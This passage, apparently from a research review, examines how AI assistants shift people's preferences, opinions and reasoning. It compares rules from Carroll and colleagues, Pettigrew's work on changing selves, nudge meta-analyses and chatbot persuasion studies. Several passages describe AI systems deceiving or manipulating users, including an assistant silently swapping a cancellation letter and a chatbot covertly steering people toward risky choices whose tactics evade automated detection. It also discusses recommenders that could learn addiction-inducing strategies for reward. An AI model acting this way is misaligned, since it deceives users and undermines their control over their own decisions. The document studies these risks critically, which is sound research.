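A designer could let the system look only one step ahead, so that it can't plan to change people for the sake of later reward. This would protect Bob in his original state, because one exposure scores −100. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep feeding them to him. It also wouldn't prevent harmful influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. YouTube explored training for longer-term results partly to avoid clickbait. Looking further ahead may create a different problem, since a system that plans over weeks could learn to make people addicted because that increases its reward.

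Another rule uses the preferences the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing. This is the idea behind the "natural" shifts in the 2022 study of simulated recommenders. It lets people's tastes develop, and it leaves Bob alone. But without the assistant, Derek would have kept longing to be a poet, so this rule also pushes him into a life he will dislike. It also gives the system no credit for helping someone improve her goals more than she would have alone.

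A stricter rule allows only plans under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Of these, it picks the one with the highest moment-by-moment score. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only plan it allows is to do nothing. The rule could stop a therapy chatbot from helping a patient who came to it to change. If θ includes beliefs, it could even stop Nadia's assistant from telling her about the curry kitchen's new cook.

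These rules also need a definition of doing nothing. For a social media feed, researchers have used posts in chronological order, random posts, another company's recommender and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues call the default they chose for their own clickbait example somewhat arbitrary. For Nadia, doing nothing might mean an alphabetical menu or no assistant, in which case takeaway adverts would shape her tastes instead. Comparing her tastes with a baseline can show how much difference the assistant made, but not that they would have been more her own without it.

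In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, which give a system no credit for results it achieves by changing a protected part of the world, such as the user's preferences. Nadia's assistant could earn credit if she enjoyed tonight's curry, but not for making her easier to please by changing her taste. This removes a reason for the assistant to target her preferences, but it could still affect them by accident. Carroll and colleagues say the approach relies on such accidental effects being fairly harmless. They add that this doesn't seem to hold in many real settings, and cite Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender as an example.

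### A veto for every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence without defining which kinds are legitimate. A plan passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about considers it at least as good as inaction. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one for which any alternative that is better for one version is worse for another.

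The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The assistant could talk Taylor into either career. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would think staying stuck is worst, as Taylor does now. The assistant may therefore encourage either choice.

Agreement like this is rare. The original Bob vetoes every exposure, so the system must leave him alone, and Derek's assistant must also do nothing. The rule also gives a veto to people who may never exist. If an assistant could frighten Nadia into eating only lettuce, the Nadia who would result could veto tonight's curry, even if nobody intended to create that version of her. A more persuasive assistant could produce more versions of her, each with a veto, so the rule would tend to permit less as assistants became more persuasive.

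The rule can also permit influence that seems wrong. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. The rule selects this plan, even though Charlie's score falls from −1 to −5 when he becomes anxious, because he worries more and still misses his target. The rule misses this drop because it never compares the calm Charlie's score with the anxious Charlie's. It only checks whether each prefers two units to one, and both do. Carroll and colleagues call this outcome hard to assess. A rule about method would at least require the assistant's warnings to be checked for truth.

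### One set of numbers and two stories

The last of the eight approaches is to decide in advance which version's judgement counts. The designer might choose the person as she would be if she knew more and thought more clearly. The system behaves well if the chosen version is the right one, but the designer needs some way to choose it. Even then, serving that version may change it, as happened to Derek.

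Carroll and colleagues use the example of Diana to show how hard the choice is. She is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. These scores are the same as Bob's, and the two situations change in the same way.

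| Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
| The person at each moment, over three or more steps | Expose | Leave alone | Nudge |
| The person at the end | Expose | Push, then stop at the last step | Nudge |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
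| The person at each moment, with no change to preferences allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Every version, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| One version chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the scores can't do both, because Bob and Diana have the same scores. Others might say Diana is entitled to an evening on the couch. Either way, the decision depends on facts that aren't in the scores, such as whether Diana signed up for a trainer and whether what Bob hears is true.

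This counts against using "before" or "after" alone to settle the matter, and it favours the views on which method or permission decides. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can score changes in their own preferences, which would include meta-preferences directly. Their examples show that each rule can go wrong, but not how often it would with real users. They also point out that people generally help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

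### Choosing to become someone else

People face the same puzzle in their own lives. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what someone cares about and they can't fully imagine it beforehand. For example, a woman who wants to stay child-free might later have a daughter and be unable to imagine life without her. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul argued in 2014 that decisions that change the self in this way have no rational basis.

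In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a method for making these decisions anyway. He proposes that a person should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of what they value. In a later blog post, *Choosing for changing selves I*, he says that he wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

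A simple version of this idea gives Bob's original self a weight of w and the believer a weight of 1 − w. By the original Bob's scores, each exposure is 110 points worse than being left alone, and by the believer's it is 200 points better, so exposure wins if 200(1 − w) is greater than 110w, which happens when w is below about 0.65. Equal weights would therefore favour exposing Bob to the conspiracy theorists. Protecting him would require weights that take account of how he became a believer.

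Pettigrew mainly considers people making decisions about their own lives. Someone deciding whether to adopt has no reason to suspect that a company designed her future self to be easy to please. Carroll and colleagues consider his theory a significant step forward but raise other worries. A person who reconsidered the weights at each decision might keep abandoning her plans. The weights might also lead to double counting, because the original Bob's score of −100 may already include how he feels about becoming a contented believer. Paul was not convinced by the theory either.

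In 2019, Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that this test could approve a nudge that had manipulated her into new preferences, and suggested requiring her to agree both before and after the nudge that it was good for her. Carroll and colleagues' veto rule extends this idea to longer plans and to every version of the person. Pettigrew's test is easier to pass because only the versions before and after the nudge have to agree.

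Even so, it combines two decisions that an assistant makes at different times. When deciding whether to start changing someone's goals, the assistant can ask only the person she is before the change. Once her goals have changed, it has to deal with the person she has become. Derek may have agreed to become a poet, but the assistant should let him stop when he hates it.

The assistant should therefore usually accept Alice's new instruction if she has thought about it and still means it. She is an adult and isn't bound by what she wanted earlier. Before accepting it, the assistant should remind her of what she first asked and why, and wait long enough to rule out a passing craving. But if the assistant soothed away her worries to make her easier to satisfy, her contentment now doesn't excuse that. It should tell her what it did and explain the risks honestly before it treats her new instruction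 as settled.

Relying on a person's present judgement also has limits. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories and asks for more, showing them to him would satisfy his current preferences. An assistant can still decline to present falsehoods as true, and it doesn't have to decide whether his earlier or current judgement counts to do so.

### Judging a change in how someone reasons

An assistant that teaches a person a new way to reason may also change how she judges the lesson. For example, the lesson in maximising expected value would lead Nadia to give up a certain £400 for a fund worth £600 on average. Before the lesson, she counted each lost pound twice, which made the fund worth nothing to her. The earlier Nadia would therefore say that the lesson cost her £400, and the later Nadia would say that it gained her £200. Each is right by her own way of treating losses, so this case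 is as hard as a change of final goal.

Many lessons are easier to judge. Nadia accepted arithmetic before anyone taught her to add up a month of dinners, and she will still accept it afterwards, so she can check the £160 by the same standard at both times. She can check a lesson in estimating probabilities against what happens. If she likes about seven in ten of the new dishes she thought she had a 70% chance of liking, she can see that her estimates are good, whether she judges by her earlier or her later standards. Lessons like these pass Pettigrew's test, as long as she wanted them.

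Beliefs can also be checked against the facts. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to treat a mere change of belief as a change in what someone wants. They suggest a designer could score a system's actions by how the person would rate them if her beliefs were correct, so that the system gains nothing by deceiving her. It is less obvious what her final goals would be if they were correct.

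The reasoning behind a change of goal can sometimes help to decide between the earlier goal and the later one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns AI systems that learn from people's moral choices, distinguishes legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones. The system should follow a person's later choices if they reflect well-formed preferences, but present more cases and wait if her preferences are still forming. By this standard, Alice's new wish would count for more if she had reread her doctor's advice and decided that strict dieting wasn't worth it.

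But this works only if the assistant has left Alice's ability to deliberate intact. If it had first taught her to treat worry as a sign of muddled thinking, she could consider her diet for a week, dismiss each warning because it worried her, and feel sure she had thought it through. She would do better to talk it over with her doctor, or with a friend who knew her before she started using the assistant.

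## How strong and lasting is influence at each level?

Experiments only partly support the common assumption that influence on actions has low stakes and influence on goals or reasoning has high stakes. Many people assume this because of how long the effects seem likely to last. If the assistant gets Nadia to order the curry tonight, she can go back to noodles tomorrow, but if it makes her care more about her health, or changes how she thinks about money, the effect could reach every dinner she orders for years. In experiments, however, some influences on actions are large and hard to undo, and some gains in reasoning disappear as soon as people no longer have the AI. Researchers have hardly measured changes in final goals.

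### How much nudges change behaviour

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications, with more than two million participants, and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. At that size, the average nudged person does more of what the nudge encourages than about two thirds of people who weren't nudged.

Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so published studies taken together tend to exaggerate effects. Only a large effect stands out clearly in a small sample, so if small studies report much bigger effects than large ones, some failures are probably missing. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) combined several statistical models of this problem and cut the average estimated effect of nudges from 0.43 to 0.04. Using only the most precise result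 from each study, they got 0.11.

The corrected averages were about zero for nudges that provide information and for those that help people stick to their intentions. For nudges that rearrange the options, as when the assistant puts the curry first, the average was 0.12, or 0.23 with the most precise results. Both of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero.

Corrections like these depend on a guess about the missing studies, and *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that a wrong guess produces a wrong estimate. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that this happened here. The models rest on the assumption that the true effects of different nudges form a bell curve. In the data, 91% of the effects are positive, and most of them are small, which looks like the right half of a bell curve centred near zero. The models therefore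 add a left half, made up of unpublished studies of nudges that backfired. But the data would look much the same if most nudges worked slightly and a few worked well.

Even if the bell curve is right, some nudges may still work when the average effect is near zero. Under Maier and colleagues' model, those that work in the intended direction have an average effect of about 0.26. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also objects to averaging such different things. One cafeteria study in the pool, which Replication Index examined, served larger portions on some days and recorded a d of 3.08. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, which inflated d by making people's eating look more uniform than it was. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

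Government trials avoid much of the problem of selective publication, because their failures are recorded too. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 randomised trials with 23 million participants, including every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", which test nudges for public bodies. The average nudge raised take-up, the share of people who did what it encouraged, by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17.5% to 19%. In a sample of trials from academic journals, the rise was 8.7 points, from about 26% to 35%. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap. DellaVigna and Linos left changes to default options out of the main comparison, but they report in the supplement that including them makes little difference.

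If these figures applied to Nadia's 260 weekday dinners a year, a government-style nudge would lead her to order about four more curries, and an academic-style nudge about 23 more.

Newer reviews also find small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts, which drew on 6,327 trials with over nine million people. The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 after it, with wide variation around both. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) found that the average effect on climate-related behaviour disappeared after correction.

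What someone already wants explains some of the variation. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge works about as well whether or not people know about it, but its success depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), which analyses 123 trials and two large vaccination trials, also finds weaker effects on people with little motivation to begin with. This is reassuring for means paternalists, since it suggests that a reordered menu influences Nadia most when it serves a goal she already has.

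These averages don't show how long the effects last. In the pension studies, automatic enrolment raised saving at first, but most of that gain faded, so even a very strong nudge can lose much of its effect over time.

### When the assistant carries out the action

An assistant that does things for people can influence their actions far more than a menu can. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 Americans managed an imaginary $10,000 investment with an assistant's help. They decided to withdraw it and asked the assistant for a letter of cancellation. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Of these, 45 sent the suspension letter, 7 asked for changes and sent a proper cancellation, and 8 sent nothing. Of the 60 people who got the letter they had asked for, 53 sent it.

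People who received the swapped letter didn't feel pushed. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the assistant had questioned their decision, they averaged 2.57, compared with 2.52 in the group that got the right letter. Among those who sent the suspension letter, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

The swap may also have changed what some people wanted to do. At the end, 70% of that group said they preferred to suspend the investment, compared with 43% of those who had received the right letter. The experiment can't show how often people would miss such a swap in their own affairs, because the money wasn't real, the assistant's replies were scripted, and Yang measured everything in one session. But 75% is a very large effect for an influence on a single action.

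### What chatbots do to opinions

Most research on persuasion by AI measures beliefs and opinions. The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement with a policy statement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved it by about 16. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

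When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Suppose an assistant shifted someone's opinion by 5 points in a conversation every month, and 40% of the total shift remained from one month to the next. After the second conversation the shift would be 0.4 × 5 + 5 = 7 points, and it would eventually level off at about 8.3. Regular conversations could therefore maintain a change of opinion that would otherwise mostly fade. This assumes that each conversation works as well as the last, which can't be tested with a single conversation.

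Views about candidates seem harder to move. In another 2025 paper, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that favoured one of the candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

Some changes in belief last longer than a month. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth, and the effect had not faded two months later. The chatbot's arguments were almost entirely accurate and addressed each person's own reasons, which may be why the change lasted.

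A chatbot with a hidden aim can also change beliefs substantially. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. After each person had sent seven to ten messages, their belief in a statement that served the chatbot's aim had risen by 15.3 points out of 100, from about 37 to 53.

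Some of that rise may be a statistical artifact like the one Chen and Risen found in choice experiments. People discussed statements they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to be higher the second time, whatever happens in between. Comparing the study's two groups avoids this flaw because both picked their topics in the same way. The group that saw labels pointing out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden aims moved only 3.3 points, so the labels prevented a shift of about 12 points.

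People who saw no labels mostly trusted the chatbot, rating its intentions 5 out of 7 on average. Among people who did see labels, about 40% of messages still showed no resistance, and fewer than one in twenty challenged the chatbot's motives. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real warning system would not have. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their software agreed with human judges barely more often than expected by chance.

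### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases favoring one side. They were about twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph supporting that side, and in a survey straight afterwards their own opinions leaned the same way. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

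*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, tested the same idea with about 2,600 people on issues such as the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were again unaware of it. The suggestions influenced people more than reading a list of similar arguments did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

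The suggestion targets the next few words, so it is narrowly an action-level influence, but it also affects the writer's opinions. Earlier essay experiments on induced compliance suggested that expressing a position can affect a person's attitude. Neither writing study followed people long enough to show whether the new opinions lasted.

### Opinions are not goals

None of these persuasion studies shows that a chatbot changed what people want for its own sake. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, Lin and colleagues measured support for candidates, and Smith and colleagues measured how true a statement seemed. Someone can change their mind about a tax because they learned what it would cost, and still care about the same things.

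The death penalty comes closer to values, since people often oppose or support it on principle. Moral dilemmas come closer still. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then asked them whether it is right to do so. The advice affected their answers, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet about 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. The experiment tested a single moral judgement, so it doesn't show whether people came to value lives differently or just had a new argument in mind.

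The field experiments on feeds left the same doubt, and it would apply to Nadia too. If she starts ordering the curry after a talk about her heart, she may value health more, or she may only have learned how much salt is in the noodles.

### How long boosts last

The tutorial in turning probabilities into counts of cases took less than two hours, and its effect lasted for months. Herzog and Hertwig describe another trial, in which patients with chronic pain who were taking opioids either explored the risks in an interactive simulation or read similar information in a table. Nine months later, those who had used the simulation were more likely to have cut down on opioids or stopped taking them, and to have taken up other treatments.

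These results are encouraging but unusual. Herzog and Hertwig say that very few studies have tested boosts over a long period, and few have shown them working outside the laboratory. The opioid trial also compared two ways of informing patients, so it doesn't show how much better either was than giving no information.

An intervention can have a longer-lasting effect without teaching a new skill. One self-imposed boost, an app called one sec, lets people choose which other apps they want to use less, then makes them wait a few seconds before opening one. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57% less, but the delay was still in place when this was measured. A better test of learning would remove one sec and check whether people still opened those apps less.

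### Thinking with AI and without it

Trials in education apply this test to AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice and held back the answers, and a third with only books and notes.

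During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than those with books, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% better. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group did 17% worse than the book group, and the tutoring group did about as well as the book group. The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. The exam came soon after each practice session, so the trial shows that the help failed to teach them, but it can't show lasting damage.

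Adults learning a new skill had similar trouble in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a January 2026 study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and then take a quiz. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. Among those with the assistant, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than people who had it write everything. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and might have learned more anyway.

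Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* found only 20 strong studies of cause and effect among more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Students often did better while they had AI, but the gains could weaken or disappear when they worked without it, and according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, they sometimes turned into losses. Walker, Fesler and colleagues then updated the review with papers published up to June 2026.

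If the assistant works out the monthly cost of Nadia's dinners for her every day, she may never learn to do it herself. That hardly matters if she only wanted dinner, but if the assistant offered the calculations as a lesson, she might feel more competent when she hasn't improved.

### Comparing the levels

The table sets the main findings side by side. Opinions have their own rows because they can affect actions, goals or reasoning.

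| What changed | Evidence | Size | Last measurement | Did people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, through a nudge | 126 government trials, 23 million people | 1.4 percentage points | Varied | 3 of 91 could identify a nudge at a railway station |
| Action, through a swapped letter | 60 people in a trial of 360 | 75% sent it | Same session | They rated it much like ordinary help |
| Political opinion, through conversation | Nearly 77,000 people | About 9 points out of 100 | About 40% remained after a month | The argument was in plain view |
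| Opinion, through writing suggestions | About 4,100 people in two studies | Moved towards the assistant's view | Same session | Most did not |
| Final goal | No comparable trial | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reasoning, through a lesson in probability | Training trials | Clear improvement | No drop after three months | Yes, since they had to take part |
| Reasoning, through an ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 students | 17% worse in the exam | Soon after practice | They did not think they had learned less |

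The studies measure effects in different units, so their sizes can't be used to rank the levels. A point on an opinion scale isn't equivalent to one more person in a hundred paying a bill on time. Durations are easier to compare, but they don't follow a clear pattern by level. The effect of a lesson in probability lasted longer than a change in political opinion, but the mathematics students' advantage disappeared as soon as they no longer had the chatbot.

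*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024), a review that ranks interventions by what they target, is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Among interventions aimed at individuals, those targeting knowledge, general attitudes and beliefs changed behaviour least, and those targeting habits changed it most. Of the interventions aimed at people's circumstances, giving them access to what they needed was among the most effective. An assistant trying to get Nadia to eat curry would therefore do better to make ordering it a habit than to improve her general attitude to health.

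That result counts against the idea that influencing someone's deeper attitudes must affect their life more. But the review scores every intervention by how much behaviour changed, so one that altered what someone cares about but hardly affected what they do would still rank near the bottom.

How reversible an influence is depends heavily on the decision. In 1995, a British government committee announced that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis. The risk had risen only from about one case in 7,000 women to two, but many women stopped taking the pill, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. A woman given these numbers could correct her belief about the risk in a minute, but she couldn't undo what had happened in the meantime.

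How easily people notice an influence doesn't correspond to its level either. People tend to miss nudges, swapped letters and slanted writing suggestions, and they can misjudge how much they have learned. A boost requires attention, so it is the easiest influence to notice. Noticing an influence protects people in some cases but not others. Labels on a chatbot's tactics prevented most of its effect on beliefs. Warnings about a writing assistant made no difference, and disclosure seems to leave ordinary nudges as strong as before. The labels may have worked better than general warnings because they appeared beside particular sentences during the conversation and explained what each tactic was for.

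### Comparisons nobody has run

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to have their actions, goals or reasoning influenced and then measured all three in everyone. The closest one, which Herzog and Hertwig describe, compared several ways to encourage greener orders from an imaginary food delivery service. The most effective first asked people whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then made the greenest dish the default. Openly asking people about a goal and then nudging them therefore worked better than the nudge alone. The trial measured what people intended to order, but not whether they came to value the environment more.

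To tell a new goal from a new belief, researchers could give everyone the same facts and then ask what they would give up for the goal. For example, they could tell Nadia exactly how healthy each dish is and see how much extra she would pay for a healthier one. If an assistant raised that amount without changing how much she expected health to help with her other goals, it probably changed how much she values health itself.

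Researchers would also need to study assistants that people consult every day for months, because most of these experiments involved one conversation or a few lessons. At the end, they could tell participants what the assistant had tried to change and help those who wanted to change back. They could then directly measure how reversible each kind of influence is by recording how many participants succeeded and how long it took them.

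## What an assistant's position changes, and the rules it works under

What people may say to one another depends partly on their roles. Nadia's doctor may bring up her heart at every appointment, but a waiter who did the same at every meal would be out of line, even if his advice were good. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp (2025) argues that the norms for an AI should also depend on the role it fills, such as teacher or therapist.

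An assistant's role is hard to define. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues imagine a young person who uses an AI tutor to learn coding and starts telling it private troubles. A human tutor might notice that the conversation had changed and suggest somebody better qualified, but a general-purpose assistant will often carry on. Nadia's assistant does a waiter's job when it lists dinners and a nutritionist's when it compares their salt, and late at night it may become a confidant. Medical knowledge alone doesn't give it a doctor's permission to press her about her health, because that permission comes with a licence the doctor can lose and a duty to keep Nadia's secrets.

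Users may also misread their relationship with the assistant. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues distinguish expectations of care, hierarchy, transaction and mating. Nadia pays for the assistant and gives it orders, which suggests a transaction with her in charge, but its friendly tone may lead her to expect care.

### Reach and personal knowledge

An assistant reaches far more people than any friend does, and copies of one AI model tend to respond alike, so the effects of a consistent mistake add up. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists both points among the differences between Claude and a human professional.

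Suppose a thousand nutritionists each weigh health against pleasure slightly wrongly. Some will favour health too much and others pleasure, so their errors will partly cancel out across their clients. An assistant with an error of typical size would push all its users in the same direction. If it gave them a wrong price, they would soon find out when they paid the bill, but nothing comparable would reveal that its advice slightly favoured thrift.

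Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, add that ChatGPT tends to reflect American norms and opinions. They think people from other cultures are especially likely to pick up values from it that don't fit their own commitments. But an assistant's reach also has an advantage, because a company can measure a slant in its answers across thousands of conversations and correct it in every copy, which nobody can do for a profession.

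Knowing more about a person can make an assistant's influence more legitimate as well as more powerful. An assistant that remembers how much Nadia enjoys noodles is less likely to misunderstand her goals. But it could also misuse what she told it in one role when acting in another. If she mentions a break-up while asking for comfort, the assistant shouldn't use that to sell her a larger dinner. A therapist who did so would betray her confidence even if she enjoyed the food.

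### The company behind the assistant

Manzini and colleagues point out that a relationship with an assistant always involves a third party, its developer. A friend who recommends noodles usually gains nothing from it, but the company that runs the assistant may earn a commission. A human adviser, such as a surgeon paid for each operation, can also gain from the advice they give, but the patient generally knows about the fee and can ask another surgeon, whereas Nadia may not know about the commission.

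In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI commits to optimising for the user's benefit and not for revenue or time on site. That would rule out letting the commission influence the order of the list. Users can't check this themselves, so outsiders would need to compare the lists with the payments.

A company can also push users in a direction nobody chose. Manzini and colleagues expect commercial pressure to favour assistants that satisfy immediate wants, because clicks and ratings are easier to measure than what people would want after reflection. One user of the companion app Replika liked that a robot, unlike people, has no "baggage, attitude, ego". But a friend who sometimes disagrees can help a person notice a mistake, and an assistant that always agrees takes away that help even though every answer gives the user what they asked for.

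### Depending on an assistant

People can depend on an assistant emotionally, so that they find it painful to leave, or materially, so that they would lose something they need by leaving. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired person who turns down a support programme because an assistant already helps them get around. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, the person has neither the assistant nor the programme. In 2023 Replika's developer removed some features of its companions, and some users said they felt they had lost their best friend.

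Dependence weakens consent, because someone who can't manage without an assistant isn't in a good position to refuse what comes with it, such as a new advertising policy. Users also can't restrain an assistant as they would a friend because, as Manzini and colleagues note, software isn't affected by their anger or loss of trust.

Buijsman and colleagues are concerned with a slower effect of decision support, in which a person uses an AI's output to make a decision, as when a doctor considers a suggested diagnosis. They argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They also argue that AI systems can change people's values without their noticing, and that these changes may accumulate over years of use.

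In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. They made more errors than people without help, and kept making more after the AI's help ended. Those who trusted the AI more made more errors. In a study of biased writing assistants by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% noticed when it didn't.

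These experiments show that people can absorb a bias from a machine, but they don't show that people's values change. They measured mistakes about images and opinions about social media, and only the opinions might be close to values. The image study also tested people only once after removing the AI. The claim that shifts in values build up over the years is therefore a prediction, though a reasonable one to test.

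Buijsman and colleagues also think that changed values are harder to detect and repair than lost skills. A person can regain a skill by practising without the AI, but someone whose values have changed may resist changing them back. The argument is persuasive about repair, since that person would judge the repair by their new values, but less persuasive about detection. The Turkish students who practised mathematics with a chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so people can miss a lost skill too.

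Their remedy is to give the person and the AI separate jobs. In one breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI read the scans independently, and a patient had further tests if either flagged a problem. This arrangement detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists, and it kept the radiologist in practice. Nadia could do something similar by deciding what she fancies before she opens the list.

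What happens to people who ignore the advice also matters. In the United States, a system called NarxCare estimates whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can lose their licences, so its suggestions are hard to refuse. Nadia loses nothing by scrolling past the curry. If her employer paid only for the dishes at the top of the same list, she would be under pressure to choose one of them.

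### Carrying out a decision

An assistant that books a patient's appointment, fills in the forms and chooses the hospital can affect the outcome without persuading anybody, whereas a doctor who recommends an operation has to persuade the patient. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes the files. The assistant hasn't changed the user's goals or reasoning, but the result is not what the user wanted.

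Human agents have this power too. An estate agent can favour a buyer by returning that buyer's call first. But an assistant acts faster and may pass parts of the task to other software. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts and warns that a supervisor may see only the final output when an earlier step decided the outcome. To oversee the work, the supervisor needs enough information to understand it, the ability and authority to step in, and a procedure for objecting.

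The assistant shows Nadia six dishes, but it may have started with ninety. If it dropped every restaurant that charges for delivery, it made most of the decision before she saw anything. It could tell her about this filter in one line and let her remove it. A complete log would let her check more, although Jenkins and colleagues point out that such records can expose private information. For example, a record of why Nadia wanted comfort food may be more sensitive than a record of what she ordered.

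This power makes influence over actions more consequential than the cafeteria examples suggest. In the experiment with the cancellation letter, three quarters of the people who received the wrong letter sent it. Delegation can remove the last step that a nudge leaves to the person. An assistant that acts for someone therefore needs to confirm the choices she would care about, particularly those she can't undo.

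### What fiduciaries owe

The law already has rules for people who hold this kind of power over others. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest, such as a trustee managing a child's inheritance or a lawyer representing a client. Fiduciaries owe a duty of loyalty, which generally forbids them to profit from their position without the other person's informed consent, and usually a duty of care, which requires competence and attention.

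Manzini and colleagues observe that a company, by contrast, owes its fiduciary duties largely to its shareholders. They think the moral reasons behind the duties of doctors and therapists plausibly apply to developers too if people come to depend on assistants for essential needs, though they don't argue that the duties themselves apply directly. At the least, a developer should protect users from harm when it withdraws a service. It should also learn from users what they need, and avoid building products for needs it isn't competent to meet.

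Under a duty of loyalty, the company would have to refuse the commission on noodles, or tell Nadia about it and get her agreement. The duty wouldn't confine the assistant to one level of her decision making. A lawyer may advise her client to settle, teach him how to compare an offer with the odds at trial, or ask whether revenge is worth two years of his life. But she would breach her duty if she did any of these to raise her own fees.

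A duty of loyalty doesn't settle what counts as the person's interest. A trustee can refuse to buy a child a motorbike, whereas a lawyer mostly takes an adult client's aims as given. An assistant acting as a trustee could put the curry first to protect Nadia's heart, even though she never mentioned it. The lawyer's model fits her better because she is an adult who can state her own goals and didn't ask anyone to manage her life.

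### A study of 1.5 million conversations

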